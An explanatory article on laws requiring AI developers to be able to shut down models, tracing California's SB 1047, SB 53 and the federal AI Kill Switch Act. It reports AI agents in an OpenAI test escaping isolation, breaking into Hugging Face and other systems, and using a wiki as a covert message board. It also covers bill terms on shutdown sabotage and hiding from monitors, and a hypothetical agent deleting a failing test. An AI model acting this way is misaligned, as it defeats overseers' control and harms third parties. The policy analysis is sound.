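# Laws requiring AI developers to build in the ability to shut down their models

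## What a shutdown requirement is

A shutdown requirement is a legal duty on developers of powerful AI models to build, before any emergency arises, a way to shut those models down, and to keep it working. California's legislature passed the first detailed version, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), but the governor vetoed it. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would impose a similar duty and also let the government order a shutdown. Supporters and critics of such laws disagree about whether building in the ability to stop a model in advance makes emergency action narrower and easier to undo, or makes broad intervention easier.

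A shutdown is less disruptive when the developer has prepared for it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, advises developers to decide in advance which users to cut off, which features to disable and what customers will use instead. One stated aim is to make it easier to restrict a model as a precaution. A developer who has done this work can suspend the dangerous use and leave an emergency service connected. But an official who knows that the developer can comply within minutes, with little disruption, also has less reason to hesitate before ordering a broader shutdown.

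### How a model is made and run

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually define the category by the computing power or money used in training. The model begins as a neural network, which consists of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. The developer feeds the network huge amounts of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the connections when the model makes mistakes. The numbers that record the resulting connection strengths are called the model's weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. A second stage refines the model for particular uses. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.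 During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model from which training can resume.

A trained model is essentially a very large file. Anyone who has the weights, the accompanying code and enough computing power can run a copy. The developer normally loads the weights onto chips in its own data centers or a cloud company's, where the model answers requests, a process called inference. Customers reach the model through an app such as ChatGPT or through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. Many businesses build their own products on an API, so thousands of services may rely on a single model that their users have never heard of.

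Customers who use a model through an API never receive the model itself. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the weights stay on the developer's servers. Every request passes through machines that the developer controls or rents, so the developer can refuse one request, suspend one account or close the whole service.

Some developers publish their weights instead. Users download these open-weight models and run them on their own machines, and many make derivatives (modified or further-trained versions). *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes release as one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close an open one. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer control access, monitor use or roll back the release. Websites that host the files can delete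 them, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats as a real obstacle for casual users, but deletion does not affect copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere. Any fix the developer issues reaches only users who choose to install it.

### Capability and authority

The popular term "kill switch" covers both shutdown capability and shutdown authority. A shutdown capability is the technical and organizational means a developer has to stop its own model. A shutdown authority is the legal power of an official or court to order a model stopped. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, draws much the same line in *The Law of Stop* (2026) between "technical affordances" and "interruption authority". Perez adds that a working law must also settle what evidence justifies a stop and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence.

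The authority to stop a system and the technical means to do it can exist separately. Perez took about 1,400 incidents of AI harm from a public database, had two language models from different laboratories code each one independently, and kept 1,213 for analysis. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80 percent of them. Where a stop was possible, Perez also looked at what had been missing. For deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scoring, it was mostly authority, since somebody could have intervened but no one had a clear right to. For vehicles, robots and other systems that act physically or autonomously, it was mostly the technical means. These are language models' judgments about what might have happened, so the proportions are rough and matter less than the split between the two kinds of failure.

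Capability and authority give four combinations, and an emergency would go differently under each.

Without either the capability to shut a model down or the legal authority to order it, developers and officials have to improvise. A developer that hosts its own model always has some capability, because it can take the whole service offline. But it lacks a rehearsed way to stop part of the service, a person responsible for deciding, and a plan for the customers who depend on it. Officials can plead with the company or search for a law written for another purpose. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu described American law similarly in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), saying that nothing required developers to maintain a functioning ability to intervene.

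If a law requires only the capability to shut down a model, the developer decides when to use it. Officials can make requests, which sometimes work. In June 2026, OpenAI delayed its GPT 5.6 model under protest at the government's request, on the basis of what Perez describes as voluntary agreements. But a company that shuts down its model loses revenue and reputation, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that customers whose applications break may move to a competitor. The likely error is therefore shutting down too late or not at all. The advantage is that no outsider can use the mechanism to punish a company or suppress a product.

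If a law gives officials only the authority to issue an order, the developer must obey it with whatever tools it has. This is roughly what happened in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Anthropic could cut off access to its models, which Perez counts as an existing technical means, but it could not reliably cut off only the users the order covered. Shutdown capabilities vary in precision, and a developer that can only cut off everyone will apply a limited order to all its users.

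With both, an official can demand a limited measure and the developer can carry it out. This combination offers the best chance of precise action, but it also gives the most reason to fear overuse, because the order is easy to give and quick to carry out. Perez finds the same tension in escalators. Washington's transit authority at first did not advertise its emergency stop buttons, because staff feared that pranksters would press them and riders would fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

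Having both the means and the duty to shut down a model doesn't guarantee that anyone will do it. Airline pilots on an unstable approach have both the means and the duty to abandon the landing, but according to figures Perez cites, they do so only about 3 percent of the time.

### What a law may ask a developer to stop

Stopping a model can mean stopping its training, public access to it, internal use of it, or the use of copies held by other people. A law that names only one of these may allow the others to continue.

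Halting a training run does not interrupt service to customers, because the model is not yet in use. The developer loses time and its chips sit idle, but a recent checkpoint limits the loss. SB 1047's definition of a "full shutdown" listed training first, followed by the finished model and the derivatives that the developer controls. The AI Kill Switch Act lists inference, user access and individual accounts among the things a developer must be able to stop, but does not name training.

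Ending public access has the widest immediate effect because it shuts off the app, the API and every outside product built on them. O'Brien and colleagues note that in certain industries the interruption could cause loss of life or significant economic harm, and recommend that developers arrange fallback systems for customers in those industries beforehand.

Internal use is easy to overlook because outsiders seldom see it. Developers run models for their own research and test them before release, sometimes with reduced safeguards. During one such test at OpenAI in July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents (models that use tools and act with little supervision) escaped the isolation the company had intended for them. According to Perez, about 700 of them then compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Closing OpenAI's public service would not have stopped those agents.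 But banning internal use would deprive staff of the model they need to diagnose the fault. Rozenshtein raises this objection to export controls on weights, which could lock out the foreign researchers best placed to fix the problem.

A shutdown duty is hard to apply to copies of a model that others hold. The main case is a model whose weights have been published, but a business partner may also host a copy, or a thief may take one. A developer can write shutdown terms into a partner's contract, but has no such control over a thief or someone who downloads the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, but judged that security across the industry might not withstand sophisticated attackers. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), in its analysis of SB 1047, assured open-source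 programmers that the duty covered only models that developers themselves control, and that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". Because of this limit, the bill's main remedy would not cover downloaded copies of a dangerous open-weight model.

### Narrow and reversible action

Two useful tests of an emergency action are how narrow it is and whether it is reversible. An action is narrower when it affects fewer users, abilities and models. It is reversible if service and training can resume afterwards with little lasting loss.

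O'Brien and colleagues arrange the possible actions from restrictions on particular users, through limits on how often people may use a model and what it can do, to complete shutdown. The steps short of complete shutdown are graduated measures. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes model shutdown as a relatively extreme step that could cause major disruption if a developer carried it out naively.

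A measure can be broad on one of the three counts and narrow on the others. In a scenario that O'Brien and colleagues construct, a company learns that people are using its model for espionage and political destabilization. It caps the number of requests per hour for everyone except approved safety-critical customers. The cap affects nearly every user, but it removes no ability outright and the service continues. A narrower measure is better only if it still contains the danger. In a second scenario, attackers have learned to defeat a model's filters. The company considers keeping approved customers connected, but concludes that the attackers could hijack those accounts and removes the model from the market altogether.

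Some researchers want preparation for the broadest kind of shutdown. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, set out technical measures that would let governments coordinate a halt to dangerous development and deployment. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes a global "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for shutting down dangerous projects worldwide, and considers a moratorium that might last decades. The proposal is based on the belief that AI smarter than humans could cause human extinction. Readers who share that belief will not see breadth as a defect, and will worry more that a mechanism will be too limited to use when it is needed. The case for a narrow mechanism is stronger when the law requires a developer to stop only its own model, because most foreseeable emergencies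 involve a particular model, fault or group of users.

A shutdown's reversibility is separate from its breadth. Taking a popular model offline for a week is broad but largely reversible, while destroying the only copy of a little-used model is narrow and permanent. Reversing a shutdown requires, first, that the model's weights survive. The version of SB 1047 that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed in June 2024 would have let the Attorney General seek the deletion of a model and its weights in some cases, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act would require a developer under an order to preserve them. Even if the weights are preserved, customers may have left and applications may need rebuilding. A shutdown also cannot undo what an agent did beforehand, such as selling shares or erasing data, so reversibility here refers to the shutdown itself and not to the harm that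 prompted it.

The last condition for restarting is a legal one: someone must have specified what the developer has to prove, and to whom. Without that, a developer cannot restart even if its model's weights are intact and customers are waiting. In a survey of forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, Perez found seven with binding requirements on stopping and none that fully specifies when operation may resume.

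## California's SB 1047 and the first full-shutdown duty

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. According to Bustamante's account for the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, the Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate then approved the amended text 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, and it never became law.

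The bill changed considerably before it passed. LegiScan's legislation-tracking page *Bill Texts* (2024) lists ten amended versions between the first text and the last. The February version defined a shutdown so broadly that it could cover copies in anyone's hands, and it expressly allowed a court to order a shutdown. The version that passed covered only copies the developer controlled and did not let any official order a shutdown directly.

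### What developers would have had to build

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the form both houses passed, applied to "covered models". Until 2027 these were models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, using computing power worth more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned (further trained) a covered model became the developer of a new one if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027 a state body, the Government Operations Agency, could change the operation thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which rose only with inflation. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the 10^26 threshold, which would put all existing models below it.

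SB 1047 defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of any covered model or derivative the developer controlled. Derivatives included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. A developer could not satisfy the definition by closing its public service while staff kept using the model internally.

The definition counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a copy that the developer had fine-tuned for $1 million might not have had to be shut down. This looks like a drafting slip, since the June version had no such cost condition, and the bill required courts to construe it liberally.

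The bill required a developer to have the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began initial training. The definition of a full shutdown included stopping a training run, so the capability had to exist before the run started. The bill did not define "promptly" or require drills. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* points out that the bill also left the method open. The committee had explained in June that a developer could build the capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model, without putting anything in the model itself.

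Several general duties would have given outsiders some way to see whether a developer had built in the shutdown capability. Each year, the developer would have had to re-evaluate its safeguards and capabilities, and a senior officer would have had to sign a statement of compliance. From 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year. The bill protected employees who reported violations to the Attorney General. The duties would not have applied where they strictly conflicted with a contract between the developer and a federal agency, an exception that could have mattered in practice.

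The bill left it largely to the developer to decide when to shut down a model. Before training, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would manage the model's risks, including a detailed description of the conditions under which it would enact a full shutdown. It had to publish a redacted copy, and the Attorney General could request the full version. The bill set no minimum standard for these conditions, so developers could have chosen thresholds ranging from the first sign of trouble to the aftermath of a disaster.

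Once a developer had written these conditions, though, it would have had to follow its protocol, so ignoring its own trigger would have broken the law. The bill also prohibited developers from using or offering a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from conduct by a model under limited human supervision that would be a crime if a human did it, as well as other harms of similar gravity. A developer that learned its model posed such a risk would have had to reduce the risk or withdraw the model, whatever its protocol said.

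The bill also required a developer carrying out a shutdown to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk that stopping the model or particular derivatives could disrupt critical infrastructure. It defined critical infrastructure as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety. The requirement, which was not in the June version, did not oblige the developer to find out beforehand which hospitals or utilities relied on the model, or to arrange a substitute for them. A developer that had not done this work would have known little about the risk when an emergency came.

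The bill required developers to have the ability to carry out a full shutdown, but did not require any graduated measures. A developer with a single switch that stopped everything would have complied, even if it could not suspend one account or disable one dangerous ability. The reference to "particular" derivatives suggests that the drafters expected some selectivity, and the bill allowed developers to build finer controls and use them first. It also set no conditions for restarting a model after a shutdown.

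### The duty on computing clusters

A second shutdown duty applied to operators of large computing clusters, including companies that rent machines to AI developers. The bill defined a cluster as a set of networked machines that could perform at least 10^20 operations per second and could train AI. A cluster of exactly that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would take just under twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

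When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to collect the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator also had to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or operate models.

The cluster operator's shutdown duty attracted less notice. Lawyers at the firm Covington, summarizing the passed bill on the blog Inside Global Tech, listed the developer's shutdown duty among the main requirements but left out the operator's. Yet in some respects the operator's duty reached further. It applied to any model under the customer's control, whoever had made it, including models too small to count as covered ones. If a large customer ran a downloaded open-weight model on rented machines, the developer could not stop that copy, but the cloud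 company could. This would have helped only with the largest customers, because running a downloaded copy takes far less computing power than training a frontier model, and most people running one would have fallen below the threshold.

The operator's switch could also have served as a backup if a developer refused to act or an intruder had taken over the developer's controls. But the bill gave cloud companies less guidance than developers on when to hold back. An operator did not have to state in advance when it would cut a customer off, or to weigh the effect on critical infrastructure. Cutting off a customer's machines could disrupt thousands of unrelated businesses that rely on them.

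The fines also differed. An operator faced up to $50,000 for a first violation and up to $100,000 for later ones, capped at $10 million for related violations, and the state did not have to show harm. A developer's fine could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. But a court could impose it only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, so failing to build a shutdown capability would not by itself have led to a fine.

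### Who could have ordered a shutdown

Under the bill, no official could have ordered a shutdown directly. The Attorney General would have had to sue to compel one. The bill would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve regulations and guidance that the Government Operations Agency wrote, but neither body could have told a developer to stop a model. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of them. Examples include the theft of model weights and a model acting on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm.

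In that suit, the state could have asked for an injunction, a court order requiring or forbidding an action, and the judge could have granted any other relief that seemed appropriate. That wording is broad enough to include an order to stop a model. The Attorney General would first have had to show a violation, most plausibly of the ban on using or offering a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

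Accounts of the bill differ on how early the state could have gone to court. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary published two days before the veto, reports that an amendment requested by Anthropic let the Attorney General sue only once critical harm was imminent or had happened. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) says a court could order a developer to fix an unreasonable risk before any critical harm occurred, for example as a condition of continuing to sell the model. The passed text supports the institute's reading, since it requires harm or an imminent threat for fines but not for injunctions.

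An early injunction would still have been hard to get. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary of the last major round of changes, California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. The Attorney General would have had to persuade a judge with evidence about a technical system that the developer understood far better. These hurdles would have helped stop an official from shutting down a model for political reasons, but they would also have made injunctions much less useful against a danger that unfolds in hours. In that case, the outcome would have depended on the developer or the company running its machines.

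### How the duty changed between February and August

The first version defined a full shutdown far more broadly. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the text Wiener introduced, defined it as stopping a covered model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". The bill defined "person" to include any individual, company or nongovernmental organization. Taken literally, this required the developer to be able to stop copies belonging to people and organizations it had no connection with.

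That version also gave public officials a larger role. If the Attorney General sued, a court could order a full shutdown, and in response to harm or an imminent threat it could order the developer to delete the model and its weights. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued guidance on which AI events were likely to amount to a state of emergency and what the governor could order in response. It would also have appointed a committee to advise the governor on when to proclaim an emergency. The bill did not create a new emergency power, and under its terms the guidance would not limit the governor's existing authority. But it would have given the governor a prepared list of actions, and developers and cloud companies the means to carry them out.

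The February duty was narrower than the final one in one respect. A developer did not need a shutdown capability if it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model had hazardous capabilities. In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis prepared for the bill's hearing, already called the duty a "kill switch". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as amended on April 8, kept February's definition, court remedies and emergency provisions.

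The June 5 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) was the first to narrow the bill in an important way. It replaced "a person" with the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster. It also excluded models that people had obtained under a license granted to anyone without separate negotiation, as open-source licenses usually are, and introduced the $100 million cost threshold. For violations before 2026, it prohibited courts from ordering deletion and allowed them to order a full shutdown only if a model presented an imminent threat to public safety.

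Two weeks later the Assembly committee rewrote the definition again. It dropped the license exclusion and the reference to custody and possession, and limited derivatives to those "controlled by a developer". It removed the exemption for models that developers had judged safe, so every covered model would need a switch. It also stopped tying the cluster operator's duty to "the event of an emergency", and required the capability without saying when the operator should use it.

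The committee's draft defined a full shutdown as stopping "any" of the listed items, which could have meant that halting a training run alone was enough. The final text changed "any" to "all" and applied the words "controlled by a developer" to the original model as well as its derivatives, but it never defined control. A copy that the developer operated on rented machines would surely have counted, but it is less clear whether a copy hosted by a business partner under license would have. The February wording, which mentioned computers "remotely provided by agreement", had been clearer on this point.

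The August amendments removed full shutdown and deletion from the list of remedies. Removing deletion made it more likely that a shutdown would be reversible, though a judge could perhaps still have ordered deletion under the general power to grant appropriate relief. The amendments also eliminated the Frontier Model Division. The bill as passed had no guidance on AI emergencies and no committee to advise the governor on them.

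The developer's duty to build the switch survived through all these versions, but most of the provisions that pointed officials toward using it were dropped. That separation of capability from authority might not have lasted. After a serious incident, a later legislature could have added the authority in a short amendment, with the switch already in place.

### The open-weight objection

The most persistent complaint about the shutdown duty was that it would end the release of open-weight models. Developers cannot recall published weights, so requiring them to be able to stop every copy would amount to a ban on publishing. In a letter quoted by the Assembly committee, the California Chamber of Commerce argued that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and could face liability for uses they had no control over. Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford University,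 argued that the kill switch would destroy open-source AI.

Supporters replied that the bill covered only models in the developer's control. The strength of that reply depends on the version of the bill. The objection was sound against the February text, at least for a model that its developer could not certify as safe. Brookings maintains that versions before the June 20 amendment "unambiguously" required developer control, but the February and April definitions do not support this.

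The June 5 version did exclude ordinary open-source releases, but its wording was so tangled that the Chamber had reason to complain. It excluded access under a license "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis", and programmers had to work out that this applied to them. The rewritten definition of June 20 was simpler but created a new doubt. It included derivatives, even unmodified copies, only if the developer controlled them, but listed "a covered model" without any such limit. Brookings accuses the bill's opponents of misrepresenting it elsewhere, but concedes that Li's objection to this version was a more ambiguous case.

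The August text made clear that the shutdown requirement did not extend to open-weight copies outside the developer's control. The *Section-By-Section Summary* states this, and the definition supports it. A developer could have published its weights and still complied, provided it could shut down the copies it controlled.

Open-weight developers still faced other duties under the bill, which relied on them to judge a model's risks before publishing it. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and they had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm from derivatives. Brookings notes that a determined person could remove the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore have found a developer careless for publishing a dangerous model, however well its safeguards worked at release.

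### The veto

*SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) never mentions the shutdown duty, the cluster operators' switch or open-weight models. Newsom objected mainly that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, and was not based on empirical analysis of how AI was developing.

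Newsom did not mention the shutdown duty, although it was publicized. *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reported that the bill would have required companies to be able to turn off models they directly controlled. Newsom also agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and called for safety protocols and "proactive guardrails". The veto is therefore poor evidence of whether he opposed or supported a shutdown duty. The criticism of the bill's thresholds applies to the duty indirectly, since a dangerous model that cost $50 million to train would not have needed a shutdown capability under the bill.

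### SB 53 and disclosure

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, aimed to put the group's recommendations into law. It would mainly require large developers to publish how they assessed and managed catastrophic risks, without setting standards for how well they did so.

The shutdown duty returned in a much weaker form. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July 16 hearing, describes an amendment requiring developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control in a critical incident. A developer without this ability could have complied by disclosing that it lacked it. The committee stressed that SB 53, unlike SB 1047, would not require developers to maintain the ability.

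Such disclosure can still have some effect, because a company may be reluctant to tell its customers and insurers that it cannot stop its own model, and officials would learn before an emergency which developers were unprepared. But stating that the capability exists reveals little about how fast it works or how much it would interrupt. Another amendment required developers to report to law enforcement, within 24 hours, any incident that posed an imminent threat. Officials would have learned of the danger sooner but gained no power to order a shutdown.

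The committee's analysis predates the final text of SB 53, so it doesn't show whether the disclosure requirement became law. The law evidently did not require developers to maintain a shutdown capability, since Congressman Lieu's office said in July 2026 that no such duty existed.

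## The federal AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. The bill would require large AI companies to maintain a shutdown capability and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, without first going to court, order them to use it. The Secretary would act through the Director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of the department that helps protect computer networks. The final text of SB 1047 kept the shutdown capability separate from the authority to order its use.

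### Who the bill covers

The bill applies to "covered technology", meaning an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. SB 1047 used the same figure but also set a threshold for the number of operations, which H.R. 9917 does not. SB 1047 also counted only the computing power used for training. Development, the term in H.R. 9917, could be read broadly to include failed experiments and generating training data.

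To be a "covered entity", a company must operate a covered technology or a system that incorporates one, and must offer the technology to third parties through an API, a hosted service or something similar. It must also have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue.

A company could meet these conditions without having developed the model. A software company that earned $500 million from a product built on another firm's model could qualify, although it could shut down only its own product, not the underlying model. A cloud company that hosted an open-weight model for paying customers could also qualify if it earned enough. The bill would then cover some copies that the original developer cannot shut down, much as SB 1047's duty on computing clusters would have. A developer that published a model's weights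 and sold no access to it would probably not be covered.

The revenue condition leaves a gap for new models. A model that first went on sale in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so it might not bring its developer under the bill until January 2028, and by then a newer model may have replaced it. A court could close the gap by treating successive versions as a single technology, but the bill does not specify whether they are. A developer with a very capable model and no sales would not be covered.

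The Secretary could correct such problems. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year afterwards, the Secretary would have to update both definitions by rule. In doing so, the Secretary would consider factors including the burden on small businesses, how companies release their weights, and the need to cover firms whose work could advance AI's abilities in national security. This power would be wider than the one SB 1047 gave a state agency, because it extends to the definitions. But companies offering a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would stay exempt. Updating the definitions would help the law keep up with the technology, but would make its eventual reach hard to predict.

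### What companies would have to build

The duty would start only after the Secretary issued a rule, also due within 90 days. The rule would require covered companies to maintain the technical means to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the technology down.

The bill does not define "shut down" or explain how it differs from stopping inference and cutting off users. Staff use inference as well as customers, so the ability to stop it should extend to internal use. The bill does not list training among the things a developer must be able to stop. A judge might read "shut down" to include further training of a model already on sale. That reading is much harder to defend for a model in its first training run, because the company has not yet offered it to anyone or earned anything from it. SB 1047 required the shutdown capability before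 training began, whereas H.R. 9917 would mostly apply once a model had become a commercial success.

The bill does not specify how quickly the mechanism must work or require companies to test it. The Secretary could add such requirements, but the timetable leaves little time to write careful engineering rules. The department would have to write the shutdown rule and revise the two definitions by the same deadline. It would also have to publish voluntary standards for shutting down a model. These would be due 180 days after enactment, three months after the binding rule they are presumably meant to help companies follow.

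The heading of the bill's main section refers to a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", which recalls the title of O'Brien and colleagues' study. The text under the heading is weaker, because it only requires the Secretary to "consider" including measures that match the severity and immediacy of the risk, such as slowing a model or disabling one of its abilities. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, but could then leave all of this out of the rule. The sponsors' press release, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), says that developers would have to be able to throttle, suspend or fully shut down a system, but the bill mentions throttling only among the measures to consider.

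Companies would also have to report a covered incident to the department within 15 days of learning of it, whereas SB 1047 allowed 72 hours. Officials may hear of a large incident from the news or its victims, but they would depend on the report for anything that happens inside a company, and a model can do a lot in the 15 days before the report is due.

### What would allow an order

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a covered incident had occurred. There are four kinds:

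- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down a covered technology, or interference with one.
- Conduct by the technology that its developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- Concealment by the technology of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

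Under the bill, unintended conduct is the only kind that must cause harm to count as a loss-of-control scenario. The bill's examples of such a scenario include a model that disobeys instructions in a high-stakes setting, changes its safety restrictions without permission or gains unauthorized access to its own weights. These are only examples, and the definition itself sets no minimum level of danger. The Reuters report *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes the scenario more narrowly than the text does, as a "risky action" that the developer did not intend.

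Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to fix some software, and the agent deletes the test the software keeps failing. The agent has pursued a goal nobody intended, so the bill, taken literally, would require the company to report this to the Department of Homeland Security and would allow the Secretary to issue an order about it.

Some much more serious events would not count as covered incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, which SB 1047 listed as reportable, or the discovery that a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The Secretary could act only after an incident had occurred, however good the evidence that one was coming. The bill does not require the danger to be continuing when the Secretary acts.

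### From the order to the appeal

Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The bill sets no standard of proof and gives the company no hearing beforehand.

The main limit on an order's breadth is that the action must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. For the deleted test, this should rule out anything drastic. An order "may include" any of the actions that companies must be able to take, and that wording leaves room for others, such as slowing the service or perhaps halting a training run.

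The proportionality test compares the action with the incident but does not mention harm the action itself might cause. The Secretary must consider critical infrastructure when writing the general rule, but the bill does not repeat that instruction for individual orders. A company could still argue that disconnecting a hospital's software was disproportionate, but it would have a stronger case if the bill explicitly included such harm in the test.

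As soon as practicable after receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records of how the system has been running), tell operators and users, as far as practicable, about the order and its possible effects on them, and confirm to the Secretary that it had complied. The department would then have to verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or some other forensic review. The Secretary would also have to send Congress a report identifying the company, the actions and the reasons for the order, but the bill sets no deadline for it.

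A company would have 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the petition would be considered denied. The Secretary, who issued the order, could therefore reject the petition without giving a reason, after the model had been offline for up to a week.

The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review the order within 60 days of its issue. H.R. 9917 does not require the company to petition the Secretary first, so it could probably go to court on the first day. The bill does not require the court to rule quickly, but federal appeals courts can generally suspend an agency's order while they review it, and the bill does not take that power away. Only the company has these rights, so a hospital or business that depended on the model could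 not use the bill's appeal procedure.

The introduced text sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting one. An order issued after a brief incident could remain in force until the Secretary withdrew it or a court struck it down. This omission undermines reversibility more than any other in the bill, because the model would stay offline if officials did nothing.

### Penalties and an exception

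The Secretary could fine a company up to $2 million a day for violating the law, or up to $20 million a day for violating its emergency provisions, in both cases after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Unlike SB 1047, the bill would allow a fine for a missing shutdown capability even if its absence had caused no harm or imminent threat.

The fines would hurt companies with less revenue more. A company earning $500 million a year from its model takes in about $1.4 million a day, so a fine of $20 million a day would be ruinous. A company earning $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day and could pay the maximum while keeping most of its revenue. The department could also refer a violation to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal court for "appropriate relief", presumably including an order to comply.

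One clause could weaken these penalties considerably. A violation caused by a "technical defect" does not count under the bill if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This makes sense for a fault found in a routine check, but read literally, the clause would also excuse a shutdown mechanism that failed during an emergency, as long as the company repaired it within that time.

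Outsiders would find it hard to judge how good the mechanisms were. The bill exempts nonpublic information that companies submit to the department from federal, state and local freedom-of-information laws. SB 1047 would have required developers to publish a redacted protocol, but this bill has no similar requirement.

### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face break-in?

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) calls the break-in "the breach behind the bill". The sponsors' print for the U.S. House of Representatives is dated July 13, eight days before the disclosure, so they had apparently drafted the bill before OpenAI's role was public. The break-in gave them a reason to press for the bill, but the earlier drafting may explain why its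 definitions fit the incident awkwardly.

Hugging Face was the first to announce the breach, which it attributed to an autonomous AI agent. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the agent combined OpenAI's GPT with an unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI said it had been measuring models' hacking ability in an internal evaluation that prompted them to attempt complex attacks.

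The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that OpenAI has since admitted that its agents also hijacked a German wiki to use as a covert message board, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users, and broke into a nonpublic Australian government Medicare portal.

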